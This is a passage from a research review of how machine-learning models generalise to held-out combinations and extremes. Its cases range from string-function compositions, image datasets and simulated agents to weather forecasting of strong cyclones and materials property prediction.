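Larger gains came from a task in which the model writes out its reasoning. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 functions that transform strings of characters, taken from a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues. If $g$ reverses a string and $f$ writes it twice, then $f(g(\text{ab}))$ is "baba". A model that can apply $f$ and $g$ separately may still fail on $f(g(x))$, because it must also pass the result of one step to the next. Kong and colleagues therefore also varied which earlier results each step receives (the routing).

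They fine-tuned a model on written solutions to problems three functions deep, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. The test compositions appeared in neither stage. On unseen compositions four functions deep, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8 |
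| Then reinforcement learning on compositions of three | 42.6 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same model and ran for 300 steps, so the gap between 14.8 and 42.6 reflects what the model was trained on. The comparison with fine-tuning alone is harder to interpret, because that model had no extra training.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement-learning problems, and accuracy on compositions containing those functions fell. Practising the missing functions one at a time did little to improve accuracy on deeper compositions, but practising them inside compositions largely restored it. Similarly, learning "jump" on its own was not enough for the networks in SCAN to use it in longer commands.

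Kong and colleagues explain the results with a theorem similar to the one in *Learning by Analogy*. Their theorem requires training to have included a compatible example of every local connection in a new composition. The solutions used for fine-tuning always combine functions and routing in the same ways. In reinforcement learning, the model tries variations and is rewarded for those that work. As in Fu and Liu's experiment, this can strengthen only steps that the model already sometimes takes.

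They also found that the two stages worked best together when they used different compositions. Accuracy on unseen compositions was lowest when fine-tuning had already covered every composition in the reinforcement-learning stage. They attribute the benefit of using different compositions to exploration beyond the fine-tuning examples. Another possible reason is that the model sees a wider variety of compositions across the two stages, which should also help under ordinary training.

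### Small models, large models and the gaps that remain

One objection to experiments like SCAN is that a small network trained from scratch on a toy language may reveal nothing about a large model trained on much of the internet. Kong and colleagues partly concede this and describe synthetic tasks as a tool for isolating causes, not a substitute for realistic tests. Researchers have used the three data sets with both kinds of model, which allows a rough check. The figures are percentages correct, and the ranges cover different models and rewards.

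| Test | Small networks, original settings | Small networks, improved settings | Pretrained 7–8B models, fine-tuned | The same, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length (cut-off 22) | 13.8–20.8 | 20 | 11.9–18.4 | 18.5–23.4 |
| COGS | 16–35 | 81 | 81.1–82.1 | 82.9–83.9 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 14.9–18.9 | 20 | 78.7–81.1 | 80.5–83.9 |

Larger pretrained models did better on CFQ than one would expect from the small networks' failure. They still failed the SCAN length test, where models with billions of parameters did no better after ordinary fine-tuning than a recurrent network from 2018. On COGS, the pretrained models scored about the same as a well-trained small Transformer, and both scored below the 86 per cent that a model would get by solving all the lexical cases and nothing else.

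These comparisons are limited because pretraining can fill the gap that a test relies on. "Jump" was a new word for Lake and Baroni's networks, but it appears in countless sentences in Llama's training data. Results from a small model show how a training method handles a gap that certainly exists, while a pretrained model's score also depends on whether its earlier training filled the gap. None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026, so we cannot infer an error rate for one from them. They show that pretraining may or may not remove a failure found in a small model, and that the only way to find out is to run the test again.

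Random splits have been easy since the start, and a well-configured network now handles lexical gaps in COGS. CFQ's MCD splits remain very hard for small Transformers trained from scratch, but pretrained models get most of the questions right. New structures and long answers that combine patterns for the first time are still hard for a model that must produce the whole answer from examples alone. By 2022, step-by-step prompting had raised accuracy on SCAN and COGS above 99 per cent, but the researchers had worked out how to divide the problem and shown the model how to do it.

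## Experiments with held-out combinations in images and simulated worlds

When researchers leave pictures out of training at random, image models get nearly all of them right, but the models often fail when a whole region of combinations is missing. Training on more combinations usually helps more than training on more pictures of the same ones, though adding one combination can lower accuracy on another. In simulated worlds, trained agents have applied familiar verbs to new objects, but they have also skilfully pursued the wrong goal when two things that always occurred together in training no longer did.

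### Four ways to leave pictures out

An image set with known factors contains a picture for every combination of their values, so a researcher can leave any combination out of training and then test a model on it. MPI3D, for example, has 1,036,800 photographs of an object on a robotic finger, one for each combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions on each of two axes.

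Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models on MPI3D and three other image sets, using 17 methods. Each model had to report the value of every factor in a picture. The training sets contained about 30 per cent of the pictures, chosen in one of four ways. For MPI3D, these were:

- **Random:** any 30 per cent of the photographs.
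- **Held-out combinations:** photographs in which at least one of the two positions is among the six lowest values on its axis. In the test photographs, both positions are higher.
- **Interpolation:** no photographs with certain values that lie between others, such as the middle camera height.
- **Extrapolation:** no photographs with the highest values, such as the last four positions on each axis.

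The table gives the results for a convolutional network, a standard image model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The scores are $R^2$ values multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

| Image set | Random | Held-out combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 100.0 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |
| Shapes3D (objects in a room) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
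| CelebGlow (generated faces) | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D (photographs) | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

The dSprites row uses a version of the dataset with rotations limited to under 90 degrees, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Held-out combinations were the hardest test on dSprites but the easiest of the three systematic tests on Shapes3D, so Kirk and colleagues' ranking of difficulty does not hold for every task.

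Twelve of the 17 methods scored above 95 on MPI3D's random split, but none scored above 49 on its held-out combinations. Computer-drawn versions of the same scenes gave broadly similar results, so the use of photographs doesn't explain the low scores. Pretraining on a large collection of ordinary photographs helped with only some kinds of gaps in the training data. It raised the extrapolation score of one network, ResNet-50, from 22.0 to 54.1, but the network's score on held-out combinations fell from 26.3 to 23.8.

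Changing the architecture's inductive bias also helped on some datasets but not on others. The dSprites images show flat shapes on a plain background, and position is one of the main things to predict. A convolutional network that receives each pixel's coordinates as an extra input scored 99.1 on the held-out combinations in this dataset. On MPI3D, which shows a robot arm in a room, the same network scored 27.7, slightly below the ordinary network.

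Shapes3D may be easy because each thing stays in roughly the same place, which Schott and colleagues suggest lets a model read the colour of the floor or wall from a fixed spot. The gap in its training data is also narrower than in MPI3D. A training picture in Shapes3D needs only one of four factors to have its lowest value, so every pair of values occurs somewhere in training, whereas in MPI3D pairs of higher positions never occur. But covering every pair is not enough by itself, because the training pictures in dSprites also do so and the ordinary convolutional network scored only 53.3 there.

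### Which part of the prediction fails

In a further test, Schott and colleagues gave only one factor an unseen value and scored each factor separately. The models usually predicted that factor wrongly but were nearly as accurate as before on the others, though accuracy varied more between models. For instance, a model could still predict the colour of an object that was further to the right than any in its training data.

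When a value lay beyond the training range, most predictions were closer to the training average than the true value was. Different architectures also made strongly correlated errors on three of the four image sets. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they are right about an unseen case. The same was true of Abbe and colleagues' Transformers.

These predictions do not conflict with the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found, because their result concerns inputs that move ever farther from the origin. Moving an object to the right changes which pixels are bright without making any of them brighter, so it does not move the picture farther from the origin.

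Schott and colleagues also traced the failure to the step from pixels to factors. Some of their methods aim for "disentanglement", meaning that the model represents each factor by its own number. These methods then train a small network to turn those numbers into answers. When the researchers gave the small network the true factor values instead of learned ones, it scored above 99 on every split, including extrapolation. It only had to copy its inputs, which is a linear task, so Xu and colleagues' theory would also predict its success.

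The disentanglement methods did no better on the held-out combinations than ordinary supervised training. Theorems show that some of these methods can recover the factors, but only on the training distribution. A model may represent position and colour separately in every training picture and still confuse them in pictures with new combinations.

### More combinations in the same number of pictures

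In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) varied how many combinations the training pictures covered, whereas Schott and colleagues compared methods on fixed gaps in the training data. One of their image sets contains computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles. Madan, Henry and colleagues held out five of the 25 combinations, so that each car model and each range of angles appeared in exactly one held-out combination, and trained on increasing numbers of the other 20.

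Every training set had 3,400 pictures, however many combinations it covered. As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on new pictures of those combinations fell somewhat, because the network had to learn more varied cases from the same amount of data. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially. A developer who tested the network only on the training combinations would therefore have preferred the less varied training set.

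Extra combinations might help only because some show the car from nearly the same angle as the held-out ones. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the most similar viewpoints and added less and less similar ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

They also compared one network that identified both the car and the viewpoint with a separate network for each. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did far better on held-out ones. This agrees with Li's later results on merged pictures. A pair of separate networks with an eighth as many units as an enlarged shared network still did much better, so size does not explain the difference.

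To explain the difference, Madan and colleagues measured how each unit in the last convolutional layer responded to every combination. For a unit that responds mainly to one car, let $\hat a$ be its average response to that car and $\bar a$ its average response to the others. Its selectivity is

$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a}.$$

Its invariance $I$ is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest response to that car across viewpoints, with responses scaled from 0 to 1. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{SI}$. A unit that responds fully to a Ford Thunderbird from every angle and to nothing else scores 1. A unit that responds only to a Thunderbird seen from the front scores 0, because it detects a combination of car and viewpoint and doesn't help to recognise the same car from the side.

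Specialisation scores, like accuracy, rose with the number of training combinations and were higher in the separate networks. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A network could also represent a car by a pattern across many units, none of which is specialised.

### When scale helps

In 2025 Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh ran controlled experiments with images to separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of its diversity. They varied the number of training examples, the number of values each factor could take and the share of combinations covered. They found that success on held-out combinations was driven by diversity rather than quantity. Wider coverage also made the networks' internal representations more additive, meaning that the list of numbers for a blue triangle is roughly a list for "blue" plus a list for "triangle".

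They proved that a model with such a representation can generalise perfectly from few combinations. The earlier test for additive functions gives an idea of how few. With ten colours and ten shapes, the test has 20 dots, one for each colour and shape, and a line for each combination in training. Nineteen well-chosen combinations can connect all the dots, so the other 81 can be left out of training. Large pretrained image models, including CLIP, did better than chance on held-out combinations but made many mistakes, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

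In the same year, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that simply increasing data and model size leads a standard network to generalise to new combinations. They studied families of tasks built from shared modules and proved that a standard network can approximate a broad class of these families. The number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows much faster.

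Redhardt and colleagues' result, however, requires the training tasks to cover enough of the space of combinations. The two studies therefore agree on coverage, and they seem to conflict only because "more data" can mean either more examples of the same combinations or more data from a varied source. Extra pictures of red rectangles add no information about blue triangles, whereas extra data from a varied source usually include new combinations that a larger model can use.

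Their theorem about network size shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments training often found them. When it did, a linear readout could recover a task's modules from the network's hidden activity. This resembles the additive representation that Uselis and colleagues found, though neither result means that imposing such a structure on the training cases will be enough for generalisation.

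### The training objective of image generators

An image generator has the reverse task of producing a picture from given factor values. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared generators trained in different ways on the same combinations. In one test, the factors were gender, hair colour and smile, each with two values. The models were trained on photographs showing four of the eight combinations and then had to generate the other four.

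The comparison began with two generators, DiT and MaskGIT. DiT, a diffusion model, produced convincing faces for new combinations. MaskGIT represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns to fill in hidden codes. Its faces for new combinations were often badly distorted.

The two generators differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one feature at a time, mainly using simple drawn shapes:

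- They gave DiT the same kind of picture encoder as MaskGIT. It still generalised by the end of training, so the encoder was not the cause.
- They tested MAR, which fills in hidden parts as MaskGIT does but uses a diffusion objective. It generalised well, which ruled out the hiding of parts.
- They tested GIVT, which also fills in hidden parts but predicts continuous numbers without diffusion. It did much better than MaskGIT, and the further step to MAR brought a smaller gain.

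The remaining difference is that MaskGIT chooses from a list of codes, while the other three predict continuous quantities. MaskGIT's objective gives no credit for a wrong code that looks almost right. Farid and colleagues speculate that a continuous objective makes it easier for a network to keep factors separate. Adding a second, continuous objective, which trains MaskGIT to predict its own internal representation of hidden parts, improved its results but did not close the whole gap.

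Incomplete labels also made the results worse. In one experiment, the researchers removed each factor from the label with a probability of 10 per cent. With three factors, about 73 per cent of the training labels remained complete, but even DiT failed on some held-out combinations when given complete labels at test time. A likely reason is that a model must guess an unlabelled factor from the others, and so learns the accidental correlations in a training set with missing combinations. Replacing exact values with coarse ones, such as "red" instead of a precise hue, also made the results less reliable.

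The evidence is weaker outside these small image sets. On driving videos with two combinations of turn and time of day left out of training, the continuous version of a video model matched the intended combination about 2.6 and 3.1 times as often as the discrete version, but absolute accuracy was modest. In a card-arithmetic task, a language model solved 12.3 per cent of problems that combined two rules when it reasoned through continuous internal states, against 4.9 per cent when it reasoned in words. Language models choose from a list of words, yet fine-tuned ones did well on CFQ, so a discrete objective does not completely prevent systematic generalisation.

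The conditions of the four studies fit together as follows:

| Study | What changed | What helped with held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Madan and colleagues | Number of combinations, with the same number of pictures; shared or separate networks | More combinations; separate networks |
| Uselis and colleagues | Quantity and diversity of data, separately | Diversity |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Data and model size | Both, given enough coverage of the task space |
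| Farid and colleagues | Training objective and labels, with the same combinations | Continuous outputs; complete, exact labels |

### When an extra combination lowers accuracy

Wider coverage in the training data does not always help. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2022), Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths trained models to recognise a category that depends on one factor, then added examples in which a second, irrelevant factor took a new value. The added examples often made the models worse at classifying the one combination still missing.

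In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees green diamonds and purple diamonds and must then name a green circle. The learner has never seen a circle, but its colour suggests "dax". Another learner also sees purple circles, all labelled "fep". These extra examples fit the colour rule and show that both diamonds and circles can be "fep", so a learner looking for the simplest rule should become more confident that shape is irrelevant.

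A learner that judges by overall similarity, however, gets conflicting evidence, because the green circle has the colour of a "dax" and the shape of a "fep". Before the purple circles were added, its shape matched no earlier example and could not mislead the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues call this use of similarity exemplar-based generalisation, because the learner compares a new case with stored examples.

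A kernel model like the one used earlier for the opening table shows this effect. Let "dax" be $1$ and "fep" be $-1$, and let the model have features for colour, for shape and for the complete pair. If all three are equally strong, adding the purple circles lowers the model's answer for the green circle from 0.50 to 0.29. If shape is three times as strong as colour, and the pair feature twice as strong, the answer falls from 0.33 to $-0.03$. In this second case the added examples make a correct answer wrong, though the model fits every training case with and without them.

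Dasgupta and colleagues found large effects on real text and photographs. The figures are percentages correct on the missing combination:

| Task | Missing combination | Without the extra examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive or negative? | One sentiment together with the word "film" | 84 | 30.1 |
| Is the person male? | Blond men | 75.1 | 60.2 |
| Is the person blond? | Blond men | 68.2 | 49.8 |

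For the reviews, the first model never saw the word "film" in training. The second saw it only in reviews of the opposite sentiment and did much worse than guessing. In the second row of the table, the extra examples were blond women, and in the third, men who were not blond. The total number of training examples was the same with and without them, so the drop did not come from having less data.

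The extra examples also create a correlation between the irrelevant factor and the answer. To test whether this explains the whole effect, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation, 0.58. They found no comparable drop, so the correlation coefficient alone does not predict the result. But those sets contained some examples of the tested combination (about one in eight in the version used for the photographs), so the comparison cannot show how much harm the correlation does when the combination is absent.

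These findings are compatible with those of Madan and colleagues, who added combinations evenly, so that every car appeared from the same number of viewpoints and neither car nor viewpoint predicted the other overall. Dasgupta's team added circles of only one colour. Developers therefore need to consider which combinations the added data create, as well as how many.

Deleting lopsided data is a possible remedy, but if a developer removes all blond women from training so that the model does better on blond men, blond women become an unseen combination too. The table reports accuracy only on blond men, so it doesn't show how the deletion affects accuracy on blond women. Collecting pictures of blond men, where possible, avoids this trade-off.

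### Familiar verbs and new objects

An agent in a simulated world must turn an instruction into a long series of movements. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a standard neural network by reinforcement learning in a three-dimensional room. The network received camera images and instructions such as "lift a pencil", and chose among 26 actions for moving, looking, and gripping and turning objects.

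The agent learned to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them. It then lifted the other 12, such as a toy helicopter, with nearly perfect accuracy when a second object was in the room as a distraction. In a harder task, it learned to lift some objects and put them on a bed or a tray, but learned only to lift 10 others. When told to put those 10 on the bed or the tray, it did so with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

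The verbs were favourable cases for generalisation. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in this simulation hardly depends on an object's shape, so "lift" contributes almost the same thing to every instruction. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made such consistency a condition for understanding to carry over from one sentence to another. Outside the simulation, a robot has to grip a mug and a cushion differently to lift them.

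Negation was harder. The agent learned to find named objects and to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box", but practised "not" with only some of the names. Its accuracy with the remaining names depended on how many it had practised:

| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with new names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

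Guessing between the two objects in the room would give 50 per cent, so after training on six names the agent more often than not went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" to mean "one of the other practised objects" instead of learning how "not" changes the meaning of any name. As in Madan and colleagues' experiments, more variety made the training task harder but improved performance on new cases.

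The agent's view of its surroundings also affected how well it generalised. Hill and colleagues built a version of the putting task on a flat grid seen from above and gave the agent only three objects to practise with. Agents in the grid put new objects in the right place 40 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for agents in the three-dimensional room. When the researchers kept the grid but centred the view on the agent, the score rose to 60 per cent. Further tests suggested that the improvement came from the stable viewpoint rather than from seeing less of the grid at once.

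Hill and colleagues also compared an agent with a classifier on new pairings of colour and shape. The classifier saw one still picture and had to say whether the named object was on the left or the right. It got 80 per cent right, while the agent, which could walk towards the objects and look at them from many angles, got 100 per cent right. They attribute the difference to the agent's greater variety of views, which act like extra training pictures. The agent also learned by reinforcement and could take a closer look before choosing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied training views. Even the richest of these rooms was far simpler and more regular than the real world.

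### The coin at the end of the level

In Hill and colleagues' tasks, the instruction specified the goal. An agent that learns only from reward has to infer the goal from the situations in which it is rewarded, and those situations may fit more than one goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a computer-generated game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

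The researchers then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. They had kept their skills from training but used them for something other than collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent loses its skills in a new setting.

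Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, just as $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ gave the same answers while $x_2$ stayed at 1. The goal an agent pursued therefore depended on its inductive bias, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn than recognising a coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. These agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and the misses became rarer as that share grew. If 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2 per cent of its reward, but it can recover that loss by learning to look for the coin and not by getting better at running and jumping.

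Moved coins helped, whereas purple circles did harm, because the moved coins added cases in which the two possible goals conflict. Levels with moved coins had been outside the support of the training data but were now rare cases inside it, so the improved agents were no longer generalising zero-shot to them. To use this remedy, the researchers had to know in advance that the coin's position was worth varying.

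## Experiments that remove part of a scientific record

A weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast them, although its training data included many weaker ones. Its forecasts were much better when researchers removed only one ocean's strong cyclones from the data. Experiments on materials and proteins show a similar pattern. Models often predict a missing case well if the remaining data contain cases that behave like it, but it is hard to know in advance which cases behave alike.

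These experiments start from a large scientific record, such as four decades of weather, and delete or hold back a part whose true values are known. The gaps are more realistic than those in an invented language or drawn shapes, but researchers have less control over what else changes when they remove something.

### Deleting the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

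A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. Sun and colleagues removed the moments at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly means storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. This took away a quarter of the data. They compared five training sets:

| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
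| Random | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics |
| No Western Pacific | Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only |
| No North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only |

The random set shows whether less data alone is enough to cause a failure. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights. They tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, and forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

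For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full and random sets showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones tracked its growth for about a day. In the forecast, growth then slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

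An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained on the first three sets were about equally accurate on global weather and on weak cyclones. Those trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as those trained on the full data, but a forecaster using them would have expected only a moderate storm.

The networks' training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them and were not removed. These examples did not help with tropical cyclones, which have different physics. Tropical cyclones grow from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms outside the tropics grow from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere. Wind speeds in the tropics also rise markedly as pressure falls, whereas low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with little wind.

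### Removing strong storms from one ocean

When the training data lack strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, a strong Western Pacific cyclone is a held-out combination, because the data still contain strong cyclones in other oceans and weak ones in the Western Pacific. Predicting the same storm requires extrapolation if strong cyclones are removed everywhere.

The networks trained without one ocean's strong cyclones predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. Their forecasts were worse overall than those from networks trained on the full data, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, but were about as good for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms. Of the data removed to make the set without strong cyclones, about 51 per cent came from the Western Pacific and about 9 per cent from the North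 Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues found this partial success surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They also checked whether the networks reproduced a physical balance between wind and pressure in tropical cyclones. Neither the networks trained on the full data nor those trained without strong cyclones reproduced it near the storm's centre, so a lack of physical consistency does not explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed.

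However, the deletion may have taught the networks a false barrier to storm growth. Training used the states six and twelve hours after each starting state, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two states before each pressure below 988 hPa. The remaining data included storms just above that pressure, but none that fell below it within the next twelve hours. A network that fitted these data perfectly would predict that storms stop growing there. A natural record has few storms near its upper limit, so it offers much weaker evidence of such a barrier. The forecasts' slowdown near 988 hPa may therefore come partly from the deletion. The single-ocean experiments had the same false barrier in one ocean, but their training data also included storms that crossed 988 hPa in other oceans.

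### Records broken after training

Retraining a weather model takes a lot of computing. Researchers can instead test existing models on later weather that was more extreme than anything in the earlier data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) did this for heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each location and calendar month, they took the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the record. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020 alone, where each case is one location at one time.

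Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution forecast. HRES solves physical equations that still apply when weather is more extreme than any on record. The AI models mostly did better across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking cases at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme training value.

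Two replies from 2026 dispute this explanation. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that an AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates a single outcome. Suppose the temperature in two days is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 39. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average, 39. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41, so this forecast is on average 2 degrees too low. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the temperature is 42 and the forecast is 3 degrees too low. Even a perfect forecast of the average would show the growing shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found.

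But the example does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES picked one of the four temperatures at random, its mean squared error on record-breaking days would be 10, compared with 5 for forecasting the average. HRES must have had another advantage, such as better information about extreme days, a tendency towards extreme forecasts, or a favourable choice of scoring data.

For temperature, the comparison between the AI models and HRES depends on the reference data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against the European centre's own analysis. Zhang and colleagues had scored each model against its own reference. They had also compared HRES with versions of the AI models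 for operational use, scoring both against the European centre's analysis, and HRES still did better. For wind, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference they used, so the wind results are stronger evidence of a real weakness in these AI models.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts used to calculate the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. They also counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble.

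| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast, across lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The scores above treat the European centre's analysis as the truth. The results were mixed when measured against ERA5. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 per cent three days ahead and by 19 per cent twelve hours later.

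Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based one on heat records, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms and accounts for how hot each record was. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18 to 34 per cent. When the researchers raised the threshold to two local standard deviations above the record, the advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent.

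This larger advantage is weak evidence of how well the models forecast the most extreme heat, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold. The physics-based ensemble gave such heat a probability about eight times its actual frequency, so much of the AI models' gain came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble on a measure of its whole range of forecasts. All four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble in the 203 cases of extreme cold that occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest model, GenCast-mini, did worse than the physics-based ensemble.

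These results count against the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records. They leave open whether the models can extrapolate, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another. Global training data include many temperatures of 40 degrees, even if London had never reached that. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Van Velthoven and colleagues also report that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, so a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum might already have appeared in the training data for that location. They avoided this problem by defining records against the period 1979–2021.

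The objection about averages does not undermine the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues trained all their networks with the same objective and changed only the data. Newer models are also better at cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally. But no strong storms had been deleted from these models' training data. Sun and colleagues expect that a probabilistic model would fail their test, but this is still an open question.

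### Leaving out a chemical element

A new chemical element looks harder to predict for than a strong storm, because it is a new value of an unordered factor. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests using three large databases of materials. In each test they removed every material with a certain property, trained models on the rest and predicted the removed ones. The property could be a chemical element, a whole row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. The predictions were compared with values from quantum-mechanical calculations, not laboratory measurements.

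Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the missing elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68 per cent. The training data for both methods contained no bonds between the missing element and any other atom.

The models could generalise to missing elements because they describe an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table. A missing element is then a new combination of familiar property values, or has values that fall between familiar ones. A model that gives every element its own unrelated code cannot generalise to a new element. One language model read text descriptions of the crystals, so it treated each element's name as a separate symbol. It scored well on ordinary tests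 but did worst on most of the missing elements that Li and colleagues compared.

The tree-based method also worked on a small data set. With about 1,200 structures made of the six elements from chromium to copper, it scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on each missing element, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary test.

Missing crystal symmetries were even easier to predict, because two nearly identical crystals can belong to different symmetry classes. A slight stretch makes a cubic crystal non-cubic, so training data with every cubic crystal removed still contain many that are almost cubic.

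Most of the failures involved a few non-metals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but still ranked them fairly well, with correlations of 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. Li and colleagues traced most of the error to chemistry, since these elements affect energy in a way that data on other elements do not show. They ruled out a shortage of training data as the main cause.

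### How Li and colleagues identified unfamiliar materials

Li and colleagues distinguished test materials that merely belong to a missing category from those that lie far from the training data in the model's own description. Their method had three steps:

1. They took the list of numbers by which a trained model represents each material. For the tree-based methods, they used the chemical and structural properties given as inputs.
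2. They compressed these lists into a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. They estimated how densely the training materials fill the map at the position of each test material. Below a fixed density, they counted the material as outside the training data.

The table gives the share of test materials that the method placed inside:

| What they left out | Inside (per cent) |
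|---|---|
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93 |
| Structures with five or more elements | 92 |
| Magnesium | 76 |
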